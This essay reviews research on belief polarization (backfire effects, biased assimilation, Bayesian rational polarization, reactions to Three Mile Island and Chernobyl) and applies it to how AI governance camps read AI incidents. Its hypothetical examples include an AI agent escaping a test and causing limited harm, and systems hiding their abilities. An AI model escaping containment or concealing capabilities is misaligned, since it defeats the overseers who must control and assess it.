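The idea that persuasion can have the opposite of its intended effect goes back to a 1944 study of American voters, according to Guess and Coppock. The study mentioned in passing "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. The idea became famous in 2010, when Nyhan and Reifler gave people mock news articles containing misinformation and added a correction for some. In one experiment, the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired only among conservatives who considered Iraq the most important issue facing the country, a pattern Nyhan and Reifler found after the fact.

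In 2014, Nyhan and other colleagues similarly reported that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who already distrusted vaccines less inclined to vaccinate. Nyhan and Reifler found the same effect in 2015, but another researcher who repeated the 2015 experiment in 2017 did not find it.

In the largest test, Wood and Porter (2018) ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people on 52 issues and could not reproduce the backfire effect. Guess and Coppock describe 36 of these tests and report backfire in only one. A 2020 review offered three explanations for these failures: the effect is hard to detect in whole groups, it depends on a particular claim, situation or person, or it does not exist.

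Nyhan and Reifler have largely accepted this. A fact-checking study they published with Wood and Porter in 2020 again found no backfire, and a year later Nyhan called the effect extremely rare. *Corrections vs. Prebunking* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2023), which Nyhan and Reifler co-wrote, compares two ways of correcting false claims of election fraud, citing credible sources and warning people about the claims in advance. They would have had little reason to make that comparison if they expected corrections to make matters worse. Someone correcting a false detail in an AI incident report therefore has little reason to fear strengthening the belief she is trying to correct.

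### Whether short messages threaten anyone

Defenders of the hardening view can reply that participants in these experiments had too little at stake. If people mainly protect their standing among friends and allies, as Kahan argues, an anonymous survey with a chart of murder rates doesn't threaten it. Gun control was prominent in the news in June 2016, but it may not have mattered much to the people taking the survey.

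The political scientist Yamil Velez took this objection seriously. In the essay *The Fairest Test*, he recalls training at Stony Brook University, where Lodge and Taber worked, and feeling disloyal when his own research on misinformation kept showing people moving towards the evidence. He wanted to give motivated reasoning its "most generous possible test", which meant asking people what they cared about and challenging them on that. A language model made it possible to write a separate argument for each of thousands of participants, which nobody could have done by hand.

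*Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) reports five experiments in which people named a political issue they cared about deeply and said where they stood. OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 then wrote arguments about that position. People had reason to defend these views. In the second experiment, 76 percent had held theirs for more than four years, and average certainty was 96 out of 100.

| Experiment | People | What they read | Main result |
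|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 analyzed | Four one-sentence arguments, for, against or mixed | No change in strength of view, and a small loss of certainty in one comparison |
| 2 | 1,137 analyzed | The same, a week after the first survey | No change in strength of view, and a small loss of certainty |
| 3 | About 2,000 recruited | A forceful but civil paragraph against their position | Strength of view fell by 0.51 on a seven-point scale |
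| 4 | 2,017 | A hostile paragraph against their position | Willingness to defend it rose by 0.19 points, extremity by 0.18 |
| 5 | 1,922 | A civil or a hostile paragraph | Civil: willingness to defend fell by 0.22. Hostile: extremity rose by 0.20 |

Participants in the first two experiments treated unwelcome arguments much as Edwards and Smith's students had. In the first, people spent about 5 percent longer on opposing arguments, and the share of disparaging comments was 9 percent among people who read only supporting arguments and 25 percent among those who read only opposing ones. Yet participants did not polarize, even when Velez and Liu told them not to worry about accuracy. Biased assimilation is therefore not enough to produce polarization, even on the issues people care about most. In the third experiment, politically knowledgeable people softened their views more than others did,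 the opposite of what Taber and Lodge would predict.

Hostile arguments had a different effect. Someone who wanted free public universities might read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. Because so many people already scored at the top of the usual scales, Velez and Liu devised new ones for the last two experiments. One measured whether people would defend their position in settings such as a public interview. The other, which Velez and Liu call extremity, measured what people would sacrifice for their position. People who had read a hostile attack scored higher on both than people who had read an unrelated text.

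The evidence that hostility hardens people is weaker than the evidence that civil arguments do not. In the fifth experiment, the hostile paragraph again raised extremity, by 0.20 points, but did not change willingness to defend the position. The civil paragraph raised extremity by 0.09 points, but both that effect and the difference between the two paragraphs' effects could be due to chance. Willingness to defend a position in public also differs from believing it more strongly, since a person who has just been insulted may want to argue back without being any surer that she is right.

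Reminding people that they belong to opposing groups may have a similar effect even if nobody insults them. *Us vs Them* (Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini, 2026) reports an online experiment with 12,960 Americans in which drawing attention to an economic or cultural conflict, without giving any news about it, increased disagreement on a range of political issues by 8 to 35 percent. Gennaioli and colleagues think people adopt the stereotypical views of whichever group the conflict brings to mind. But group loyalty does not always block persuasion. Velez and Liu cite a 2023 study in which messages persuaded people almost as well when those people learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message.

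After an AI incident, people encounter both the evidence and the argument about it. A treaty opponent who reads a sober account of how an agent escaped its test may become slightly more worried. If she first learns of the incident from a post calling people like her industry shills, she may instead become more determined to defend her position. The camps could then move apart even though the facts alone would have moved them in the same direction. Researchers would need to separate these two influences, which they can't do just by comparing what the camps say before and after the incident.

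### Whether averages hide a committed minority

If 90 people in 100 each move one point towards the evidence and the other ten each move two points away, the average still moves 0.7 points towards it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can move towards the evidence while some people move away. They can show that backlash occurs if a group's average moves away from the evidence, but they can't show that it never occurs, because nobody can observe what the same person would have thought without the information.

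They can narrow down where such a minority might be. Guess and Coppock looked separately at people with strong initial views, in the top or bottom quarter. On the minimum wage, these people raised their preferred amount by $0.71 after the videos in favor and lowered it by $1.54 after the videos against. On capital punishment, they became less convinced that it deters crime after reading reports that it does not. The only sign of backlash was among people who said gun control mattered little to them, the group where the hardening view would least predict it. It was weak enough to be due to chance, given how many groups the researchers compared.

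Guess and Coppock also used a statistical model to predict each person's response from their characteristics, and estimated that 93 percent of people would respond positively to positive information. According to the *Errata*, rerunning the model gave between 97.7 and 99.6 percent. These estimates make a large hidden minority less likely, but the model can only pick out people who differ in ways the researchers recorded. It would miss, for example, someone who reacts badly because she has staked her career on a position.

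In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at people with extreme politics. The team included researchers who had publicly disagreed about whether conservatives are most resistant to changing their minds, extremists are, or everyone is equally resistant. Of the 44 measures of rigidity they reviewed, the only one they all considered fair was how far people change a belief when they see evidence for it.

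Their two studies covered 6,181 Americans. Each person rated the accuracy of several political claims from 0 to 100, for instance that the economy does better under Democratic presidents or that state economies do better under Republican governors. Then they read that university research supported the claims, and rated them again. Depending on the claim, between 54 and 68 percent of people moved towards the evidence and between 11 and 25 percent moved away.

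For the second study, Bowes and colleagues recruited extra people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative. Liberals moved an average of about 15 points towards the evidence, and conservatives about 13. Each additional standard deviation of extremity reduced this movement by at most 1.5 points, so someone two standard deviations more extreme than average would still move about 11 points instead of 14.

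Up to a quarter of people moved away from the evidence, but some of that movement is noise, because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. Neither study had a comparison group that rated the claims twice without seeing any evidence. The movement towards the evidence may partly come from people trying to give the answer the researchers seemed to want. People also rated randomly chosen claims, so some of the evidence they accepted made their own side look good. The results are stronger evidence that extremists respond much like other people than that opposing sides move in parallel.

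Bowes and colleagues also caution that their extremists were ordinary citizens, and that members of radical groups might respond differently. The people who lead the governance camps might too. They have signed open letters, testified to legislatures and built organizations around a view of AI, and none of these experiments included enough people like them to show how they respond to unwelcome evidence.

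## The view that moving apart can be reasonable

Lord and colleagues treated polarization as a failure of reasoning, and most of their critics doubt that polarization happens often. Other psychologists, economists and philosophers accept that people sometimes move apart but argue that this doesn't require bad reasoning. If these writers are right, an ambiguous incident could drive the governance camps apart even if everyone in them cared only about getting the answer right.

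### Equal evidence and a wider gap

The standard of good reasoning in this debate is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20 percent chance, for example, is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before the evidence}$$

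The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should make a person more confident in the claim, and a ratio below 1 should make her less confident.

In two real forecasts, a worried group put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at 20 percent, and a skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Suppose both groups learn of an incident and agree that it is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

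| | Worried group | Skeptics | Gap in percentage points | Worried group's odds ÷ skeptics' odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 208 |
| After | 43% | 0.36% | 42.5 | 208 |

As with Cara and Dan, the gap in percentage points widens even though both sides treat the evidence identically. The ratio of their odds stays the same, and the skeptics' estimate tripled while the worried group's roughly doubled. The gap would eventually close if such incidents continued. Eight independent incidents of this strength would raise the worried group's estimate above 99 percent and the skeptics' to about 89 percent.

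Both groups multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so they move in the same direction. People can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about that ratio.

### How one incident can push people in opposite directions

Jern and colleagues give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger. They agree about the board and about what good chess looks like, and differ only in an auxiliary belief about who is playing which color.

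An AI incident can work in the same way. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and does limited harm before its developers shut it down. If AI is dangerous, mild incidents like this one might be the first sign. Or a truly dangerous system might cause no trouble until it could do enormous harm, in which case a clumsy escape looks more like an ordinary software fault. The table gives invented probabilities of seeing the incident.

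| How real danger would show itself | If AI is dangerous | If AI is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| First in mild incidents | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| As a catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Eva thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous, and is 90 percent confident that if it is, mild incidents would come first. Finn puts the chance of danger at 2 percent and is only 20 percent confident of that pattern. Both accept every number in the table. Assume also that the pattern is independent of whether AI is dangerous, so learning about one would not by itself change their estimate of the other.

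For Eva, the probability of the incident is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 if AI is dangerous, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.21 if it is not. Her likelihood ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.21, or 2.62, which raises her probability that AI is dangerous from 20 percent to about 40 percent. For Finn, the probabilities of the incident are 0.20 and 0.28, so his ratio is 0.71 and his probability that AI is dangerous falls from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent. They have polarized, though neither made a mistake. They would still polarize if the 0.2 and 0.3 in the last column were both 0.25, because Eva's ratio would be 2.2 and Finn's 0.8.

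If similar incidents keep happening, however, Finn eventually changes direction.

| Mild incidents so far | Eva's estimate | Finn's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 40% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 64% | 2% |
| 3 | 83% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 97% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99% | 84% |

This happens because each incident is also evidence about the auxiliary belief. A long run of mild incidents is most probable if AI is dangerous and gives mild warnings, so Finn comes to accept both claims. He can do so only because he initially thought dangerous AI might give mild warnings. If he had been certain that the danger would appear as a catastrophe, each mild incident would have cut his odds that AI is dangerous to a third of their previous value.

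Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. They considered the eight simplest ways of linking a claim, a piece of evidence and at most one other factor, and assumed that people agree about everything except the probabilities they start with. In five of these arrangements, both people must move in the same direction. In the other three, background knowledge can affect what the evidence implies, and people can move apart or towards each other. According to this analysis, any arrangement that allows people to move towards each other also allows them to move apart, although many psychologists had thought that only the first could be rational.

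When Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to the three arrangements, people moved apart in about 5 to 12 percent of trials. Reasonable polarization is therefore not extremely rare, although we can't tell from random probabilities how often it occurs in real disputes. They think it may have occurred in the dispute over nuclear power. A contained breakdown will reassure someone who expects breakdowns at any plant and expects a safe plant to contain them, but it will alarm someone who thinks a safe plant doesn't break down.

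### Whether people actually reason this way

The students in the 1979 experiment could also have polarized without bias. In one explanation from Jern and colleagues, a supporter of the death penalty is 80 percent sure that it deters murder and 80 percent sure that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that experts' studies usually find the truth when the experts are right. She also assumes that when the experts are wrong, their preconceptions interfere so much that a study is equally likely to support either conclusion.

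If she is right about the death penalty and about the experts, she should expect mixed results. If the experts are right that it doesn't work, nearly all the studies should find that it doesn't. One study on each side therefore supports her view. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, her confidence that the death penalty works rises from 80 percent to about 88, while that of an opponent with the opposite beliefs falls from 20 percent to about 12. Nobody asked the students what they thought experts believed, so this explanation is only a possibility, which is all Jern and colleagues claim.

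To test whether people can reason in this way, the researchers invented a medical puzzle that let them control participants' background beliefs. They asked 417 people, recruited online, to judge which of two classes of disease a patient had. Each class contained two diseases, and a chart showed how common each of the four was. The participants then saw two test results that contradicted each other.

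In one version, one test pointed to a common disease in the more likely class and the other to a rare disease in the less likely class. A good reasoner would doubt the test that pointed to the rare disease and become surer of her original view. In another version, the result against her view pointed to the more common disease, so she would become less sure. In a control version, the tests indicated only the class, and she would not change her mind.

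Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people. The table compares their results with those from the participants whom Jern and colleagues reminded that the two tests could not both be right.

| Share of participants who | Jern and colleagues | Gelpí and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
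| became surer when they should have | 43% | 45% |
| became surer in the control version | 22% | 31% |
| became less sure when they should have | 63% | 53% |
| became less sure in the control version | 39% | 28% |

People responded to the background information they had, which is hard to explain if they only look for support for what they already think. But many got the puzzle wrong. Among participants in the original experiment who received no reminder, the most common response to the version that should have made them surer was to become less sure.

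Gelpí and colleagues also measured how far people moved. An ideal reasoner who thought one class 65 percent likely should have moved to 83 percent in the version that called for greater confidence, but on average people's certainty rose no more than in the control version. Gelpí and colleagues think people keep only about two possibilities in mind at once, which makes them more cautious than the ideal. This may be one reason researchers find it hard to produce polarization in experiments. It also suggests that even if the camps have good reasons to move apart after an AI incident, they may move less than those reasons justify.

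### Doubting unwelcome evidence

Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, asked whether people update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires or absorb information selectively. Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, calls their essay a direct challenge to the traditional view that party loyalty filters what people perceive. Jern and colleagues cite Gerber and Green among those who hold that it can be rational to rate evidence lower because it conflicts with what one already believes. Lord and colleagues took the same view, and gave reports of miraculous virgin births and herbal cures for cancer as examples of claims that people are right to doubt.

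Suppose Gita is 90 percent sure that AI agents are becoming harder to contain, and Hugo thinks the claim is 10 percent likely. Both think that any study of the question has an even chance of being reliable. A reliable study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time, and an unreliable one is no better than a coin toss. If a new study supports the claim, Gita should think it 62 percent likely that the study is reliable, and Hugo should think it 26 percent likely, because a surprising result is evidence that a study is unreliable. If a second study contradicts the claim, their ratings of it should be reversed.

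These ratings look like biased assimilation, but they don't lead to polarization. For both Gita and Hugo, the supportive study is 2.33 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so it makes both more confident in the claim. The second study has the opposite effect and returns them to 90 and 10 percent.

Gita and Hugo would polarize if each used their own prior twice, first to judge how reliable the studies were and then as the starting point for updating on the studies, weighted by that reliability. Gita would then go to about 95 percent and Hugo to about 5. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call this "double updating". In their model, people interpret each ambiguous signal according to their current beliefs, then treat the interpretation as if it were the evidence. People who do this can polarize without wanting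 either answer to be true. AI incidents seem especially likely to cause this error. For example, a reader might decide that an escape was "really" a configuration mistake, remember it as one, and later count it as another case in which AI turned out to be harmless.

Lord and colleagues thought the students had made a similar mistake. They accepted that the students could doubt the unwelcome study, but not that they could use an assessment that already depended on their belief to strengthen that belief. Jern and colleagues reply that doing so is sometimes correct. In the medical puzzle, a good reasoner discounts one test because of her initial view and then becomes surer of that view, as long as she leaves some chance that the discounted test was right. This reply works only where people differ in some relevant background belief, so it does not excuse Gita and Hugo, who differ only about the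 claim itself.

### Kelly's defense of extra scrutiny

Kelly defends looking harder at unwelcome evidence. He contrasts this with dogmatism, in which someone reasons that because her view is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and she can ignore it. A dogmatist's beliefs depend on which evidence she happened to meet first. If two equally reliable experts disagree, she will believe the one she consulted first, whom she perhaps chose because that expert's office was closer to her home.

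Someone who looks for a flaw in an unwelcome argument and finds a real one is better placed to judge that argument. In Kelly's example, Socrates argues that humans have immortal souls. Cebes doubts the conclusion, so he studies the argument closely and notices that a word changes meaning halfway through. He would have missed this if he had agreed with Socrates, but the flaw is an equally good reason to reject the argument whoever finds it.

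Kelly also argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on what else could explain it, and that people search harder for alternatives when they dislike the obvious explanation. A skeptic who reads that an agent escaped during a test might discover that the network was badly configured. A treaty advocate who read the same report but never looked for another explanation would reasonably take the escape as stronger evidence of danger than the skeptic does. Scientists similarly spend more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results that fit it, and Kelly doesn't think this makes them unreasonable.

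Kelly acknowledges a limit to his defense. Someone who has searched hard for flaws on only one side has a skewed collection of flaws. She may reasonably trust it as long as she doesn't know how it came about, just as she might reasonably think badly of a stranger if she didn't know that her only informant passed on nothing but unflattering stories. Once she learns about the skew, she should become less confident in the beliefs that benefited from it. Kelly applies this to himself and to anyone who has read his paper attentively. It would also apply to members of the governance camps who know about biased assimilation, and many of them probably do.

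### Whether reasonable people could see it coming

Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *Apparent Bias* that the polarization found in experiments is often what one should expect from an unbiased population. This is a stronger claim than that unbiased people can polarize. In an earlier version, *When do populations polarize?*, they say that their theory also accounts for the experiments that found no polarization.

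People may reasonably move apart after seeing the same evidence because their opinions are seldom independent of their beliefs about how to interpret it. Someone who regards mild AI incidents as warnings has probably become more worried as incidents accumulated, while someone who regards them as ordinary faults probably has not. A researcher who sorts people into worried and unworried groups therefore also unknowingly sorts them by how they interpret incidents, so it would be less surprising if the next ambiguous incident moved the groups further apart.

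Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, sees a difficulty for defenses based on background beliefs. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. So if she expects the evidence to make her more confident, she should already be more confident.

Eva and Finn obey this rule. Before the incident, each would have given it about a 28 percent chance. If it hadn't happened, Eva would have fallen from 20 percent to about 12 and Finn would have risen from 2 percent to about 2.2. Given their background beliefs, they move apart if there is an incident and closer together if there isn't. Neither can expect to grow more confident whatever happens. As Dorst points out, people who can predict that they will polarize are irrational by this standard, whatever their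 background beliefs and whomever they trust. A treaty advocate can't use Eva's defense if she already knows that next year's incidents will leave her more convinced, whatever they turn out to be.

Dorst thinks predictable polarization can still be rational, so he rejects some of the standard assumptions. His argument is about people searching their own minds for something, such as an objection to an argument. Suppose a treaty opponent looks for a flaw in an alarming incident report. If he finds one, he knows what to conclude. If he doesn't, either the report is sound or he has missed something, and it is unclear how much more he should trust it. Successful searches give him clear support for his position and failed ones give him only ambiguous evidence against it, so his confidence in it can gradually rise. Dorst reports an experiment in which such searches polarized people, and uses simulations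 to explain confirmation bias in the same way.

This would mean that people could foresee polarization from Kelly's extra scrutiny and still be reasonable. But an opponent who knows from experience how often he finds flaws in unsound reports should treat a failed search for flaws as evidence that the report is sound. If he weighs that evidence properly, his confidence won't drift on average. Dorst's defense applies to him only if he can't reasonably work out how much a failed search should count. That is more plausible for a member of the public than for a professional who has reviewed dozens of incident reports.

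### Where the auxiliary beliefs come from

All these defenses take people's auxiliary beliefs for granted, but those beliefs may result from bias. Gelpí and colleagues give the example of a study that finds vaccines safe. The finding fits the view that vaccines are safe and scientists are honest, but it also fits the view that vaccines are dangerous and scientists manipulate their data. Someone who holds the second view could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and never learn that vaccines are safe. If she came to distrust scientists because they kept reporting things she didn't like, her updating only preserves that earlier bias.

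Finn's belief that real danger would show itself as a catastrophe raises the same question. He might have reached it by studying how complex systems fail, or he might have adopted it after the last incident because it gave him a reason to stay calm. The calculation would be the same either way. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of polarization over climate change, fits networks like those of Jern and colleagues to experimental data to identify what contributes to polarization. A good fit can show that people behaved as if they held certain background beliefs, but not that they were justified in holding them.

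A second experiment by Gelpí and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. They gave 1,206 people a version of the medical puzzle set in their home state, with topics such as acid lakes and crop pests. For half of them, one answer would raise their taxes by 5 percent. This threat had no detectable effect on how people responded to the test results. But before seeing any test results, liberals and moderates were more inclined to blame human activity for the acid lakes and soil than the chart warranted. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that motives may affect which background information people consider relevant, rather than how they weigh new evidence. If so, researchers who look for bias only in how people respond to new evidence will miss it.

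Auxiliary beliefs can also go wrong without any motive. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023) discusses maternity nurses who believe that more babies arrive when the moon is full. A busy night under a full moon is rare and seems to be strong evidence for the belief, while a busy night without one is only weak evidence against it. Someone who saves effort by ignoring weak evidence will therefore notice mostly confirming evidence, whether or not the moon has any effect. Dramatic AI incidents are also rare and memorable, while each uneventful day is weak evidence of safety. A person who ignored the uneventful days could come to overestimate the danger. A skeptic who remembered every failed prediction of disaster but ignored small malfunctions could underestimate it.

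Some charges of bias can still be proved despite this objection. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of background beliefs can justify this, because a claim can't gain support from every possible outcome. Similarly, someone could reasonably treat an escaped agent as a sign of danger, or treat a year without escapes as a sign that the systems are hiding their abilities, but she couldn't reasonably become more worried in both cases.

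### Telling bias from background beliefs

Few experiments show people behaving like the gambler. Most show only that two sides rate the same evidence differently, as Gita and Hugo did without any bias. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand described the resulting problem in 2020. Because people so often already believe what they want to be true, as Hutmacher and colleagues stress, a low rating may reflect either their wishes or their prior beliefs. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) summarize the argument in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, writing that researchers may therefore mistake sound reasoning for motivated reasoning.

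James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a similar problem in 2019 about research on climate change. People who sincerely want the right answer may disagree about which sources are credible, and then respond to the same report just as motivated reasoners would. This is an identification problem, meaning the data fit both explanations and more data of the same kind won't separate them. It affects much of the evidence for the hardening view, including the ratings from 1979.

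Lilley and Wheaton describe how the economist Michael Thaler found one way around the problem. He asked people for their median guess at a political fact, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. He then told them their guess was too high or too low and asked whether they believed him. Because they considered both messages equally likely to be true, their priors gave them no reason to believe one over the other. They were still more likely to believe the message that favored their party.

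Lilley and Wheaton used a more direct method. They asked people how much a fact would change their minds, then compared the answer with how their views changed when they learned it. They surveyed 2,000 Americans, each on five of nine political issues. On climate change, for instance, people first guessed how many of the past 20 years NASA counted among the hottest on record (the answer was 19). They then rated their agreement with a statement, such as "the government should take strong action on the climate."

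Before giving this rating, some people learned the true figure and others learned nothing. A third group instead said what they would think if the figure were 19, and did the same for two other possible figures. If people reject surprising facts only because of their priors, they should take those priors into account when they imagine learning the same fact.

People who actually learned the true figure held almost the same opinions as those who had learned nothing, while people who only imagined learning it said they would hold noticeably different ones. The difference between real and imagined responses was larger when the fact was unfavorable to a person's party. The difference was statistically significant on five of the nine issues taken separately, although each comparison used only a fraction of the sample.

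At the end of the survey, Lilley and Wheaton told the people who had been imagining the figure that it was true. These people mostly kept to what they had said they would think. On a closely related question they had not answered in advance, they shifted much less than the imagined answers implied. For example, someone might keep to her prediction of how the figure would affect her view of whether the climate was changing, but not change her view of whether the government should act. A week later, the effect of having answered in advance had weakened but not disappeared.

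The method removes the simplest version of the identification problem, since an improbable fact is just as improbable when one imagines it. But the imagined answers may be less trustworthy than the answers they are compared with. People considered three figures in a row, which may have suggested that they should give three different answers. Lilley and Wheaton themselves propose that people may have exaggerated how far they would move because they like to think of themselves as open-minded. The larger difference for unfavorable facts is harder to explain this way, unless people exaggerate most when open-mindedness would be most impressive.

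A person may also fail to foresee her own reasoning. When she is told that the figure really is 19, she may look for other explanations, as Kelly describes, and think of objections that had not occurred to her when the number was hypothetical. Her response would then differ from her prediction even if every objection were good. The experiment is strong evidence that people are less open to political facts than they claim to be, but weaker evidence that this is because they want to protect their politics.

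## How opposing sides have read real accidents and crises

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose what people read and asked for their opinions soon afterwards. News of a real accident arrives over days or weeks, while companies, officials and campaigners argue about what it means. The news may also frighten people, whereas a chart of murder rates rarely does. Fear could make them more open to unwelcome evidence than they are in a laboratory, or the public argument could make them more defensive.

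Evidence from real events has its own weaknesses, partly because researchers can't randomly assign people to experience an accident. Pollsters also usually question new people each time, so they can report how overall support for nuclear power changed after a meltdown, but not who changed their minds.

### Breakdowns that stopped short of catastrophe

The closest precedent for reactions to an AI incident comes from *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (Plous, 1991). In three studies, supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that had not ended in catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards having worked, opponents on the breakdown having happened at all.

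Unlike the students in the 1979 experiment, someone who reads such an account can keep her opinion without finding fault with any of it. The paper's subtitle is "Do Accidents Make Us Safer?", and a supporter could sincerely answer yes, because a breakdown tests the safeguards under real conditions and shows engineers what to fix.

Noticing only half of such an account could be enough to make people's views diverge. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is the chance of a serious breakdown multiplied by the chance that the safeguards then fail. In the invented example below, everyone starts with the same estimates and then reads about a contained breakdown.

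| What the reader takes from the account | Yearly chance of a breakdown | Chance that safeguards fail | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only that the breakdown happened | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 |
| Only that the safeguards worked | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |

The reader in the second row ends up four times as worried as the reader in the third, although neither believes anything false about the accident. Unlike Eva and Finn, these two started with the same beliefs, so their disagreement comes entirely from what they overlooked.

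Plous's central finding is about what people noticed and doesn't establish that their opinions moved apart. A supporter might point to the safeguards and still become slightly less keen on the technology. Readers' own reports of polarizing would not establish it either, because Miller and colleagues found that reported change did not match measured change.

Supporters and opponents of nuclear power drew opposite conclusions from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979 but nobody died. The sociologist Allan Mazur writes in *Beliefs, Ideology, and Rhetoric* that opponents thought the accident had come very close to disaster and proved what they had always said, that serious accidents will happen. For supporters, the essential point was that the safety system had worked despite all sorts of errors.

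Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* describes the same split and adds that the pessimists believed only luck had prevented a catastrophe, so part of the disagreement was about a fact. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied near misses, events that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not, such as a driver falling asleep and waking up safely in her own lane. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur went on to underestimate danger and take bigger risks, for example by not preparing for the next hazard.

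If a safeguard prevented the harm as its designers intended, some reassurance is justified. After an AI incident, investigators may be able to find out whether a monitoring system caught the agent or an employee happened to open the right log. The two camps could agree in advance that the answer matters, even if they expect different answers.

### Opinion after Three Mile Island

Pollsters published more than forty surveys about nuclear power between April 1979 and January 1980. The polling firm Harris had been asking for several years whether people favored or opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States.

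| Time of poll | Lead of those in favor, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
| Shortly after | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |

Support fell a second time after the Kemeny Commission's official report on the accident put Three Mile Island back in the news. After nine months, opposition had grown by a net 7 points. Support had not fully returned to its old level, but it had not collapsed as the antinuclear movement had expected.

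Resources for the Future notes that opposition was already rising in the months before the accident. By October 1978, 56 percent of people opposed having a nuclear plant in their community and 35 percent accepted it. When CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers had hardly changed, and people who already opposed a nearby plant had little room to become more opposed.

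Beliefs about safety changed even less. In October 1978, 64 percent of people told Harris that nuclear plants were "very safe" or "somewhat safe", and 28 percent said "not so safe". In the week after the accident, the figures were 67 and 30 percent. Some people in the first group had moved from "very" to "somewhat", but confidence did not fall suddenly as support for new plants did.

Perhaps people had always thought reactors somewhat risky, and the accident led them to give that risk more weight when they considered building another. In three national polls, between half and three-quarters of people rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence, so they had not simply dismissed it. In the Washington area, about half thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely.

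The answers also depended heavily on how pollsters worded the question. Across twelve questions that asked about building plants and included a statement about safety, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much assurance the statement gave. Between 67 and 75 percent approved of a temporary halt until safety questions had been answered, but only 15 to 20 percent wanted to close every plant permanently. After an accident, advocates of pausing AI development and advocates of continuing it could probably both find polls to support their position.

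Most of these polls measured the whole country, so they can't show directly whether the two sides moved apart. The closest thing to a test was a question about sympathy for the antinuclear movement, asked in 1978 and again three months after the accident. The share of people who were neutral fell by 9 points from 44 percent, while the share who were sympathetic rose by 4. Resources for the Future prints a rise of 0.5 points among the unsympathetic but calls the two increases "corresponding", so the true figure was probably closer to 5.

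If so, neutral people had taken sides in roughly equal numbers, which is different from people hardening in views they already held. The question was also about the movement, not the technology. Someone might come to dislike the protesters from seeing them on television that spring, without thinking any better of reactors.

### Opinion after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine released more radioactivity than any previous technological disaster. Supporters of nuclear power could not say that the safeguards had worked. The table shows poll results that the risk researcher Ortwin Renn collected in *Public responses to Chernobyl*.

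| Country and question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, for and against the country's nuclear program | 52% and 46% (1982) | 29% and 69% |
| United Kingdom, for more nuclear power, and for building no more stations or closing existing ones | 34% and 53% (March 1986) | 18% and 75% (May 1986) |
| United States, opposed to nuclear power | About 44% | 49% |
| United States, opposed to a plant in the neighborhood | 60% (1979) | 70% (May 1986) |

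The British figures are the most useful because the two polls were only two months apart, whereas some of the German change may have happened between 1982 and the accident. If the two British samples were comparable, nearly half of those who had wanted more nuclear power stopped saying so. They moved towards their opponents' view, as the evidence suggested they should. We can't tell from the polls whether the 18 percent who still wanted more nuclear power became more committed to that view.

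The change lasted longer than the one after Three Mile Island. A year later, support in West Germany had recovered by nearly 10 points but was still well below its earlier level.

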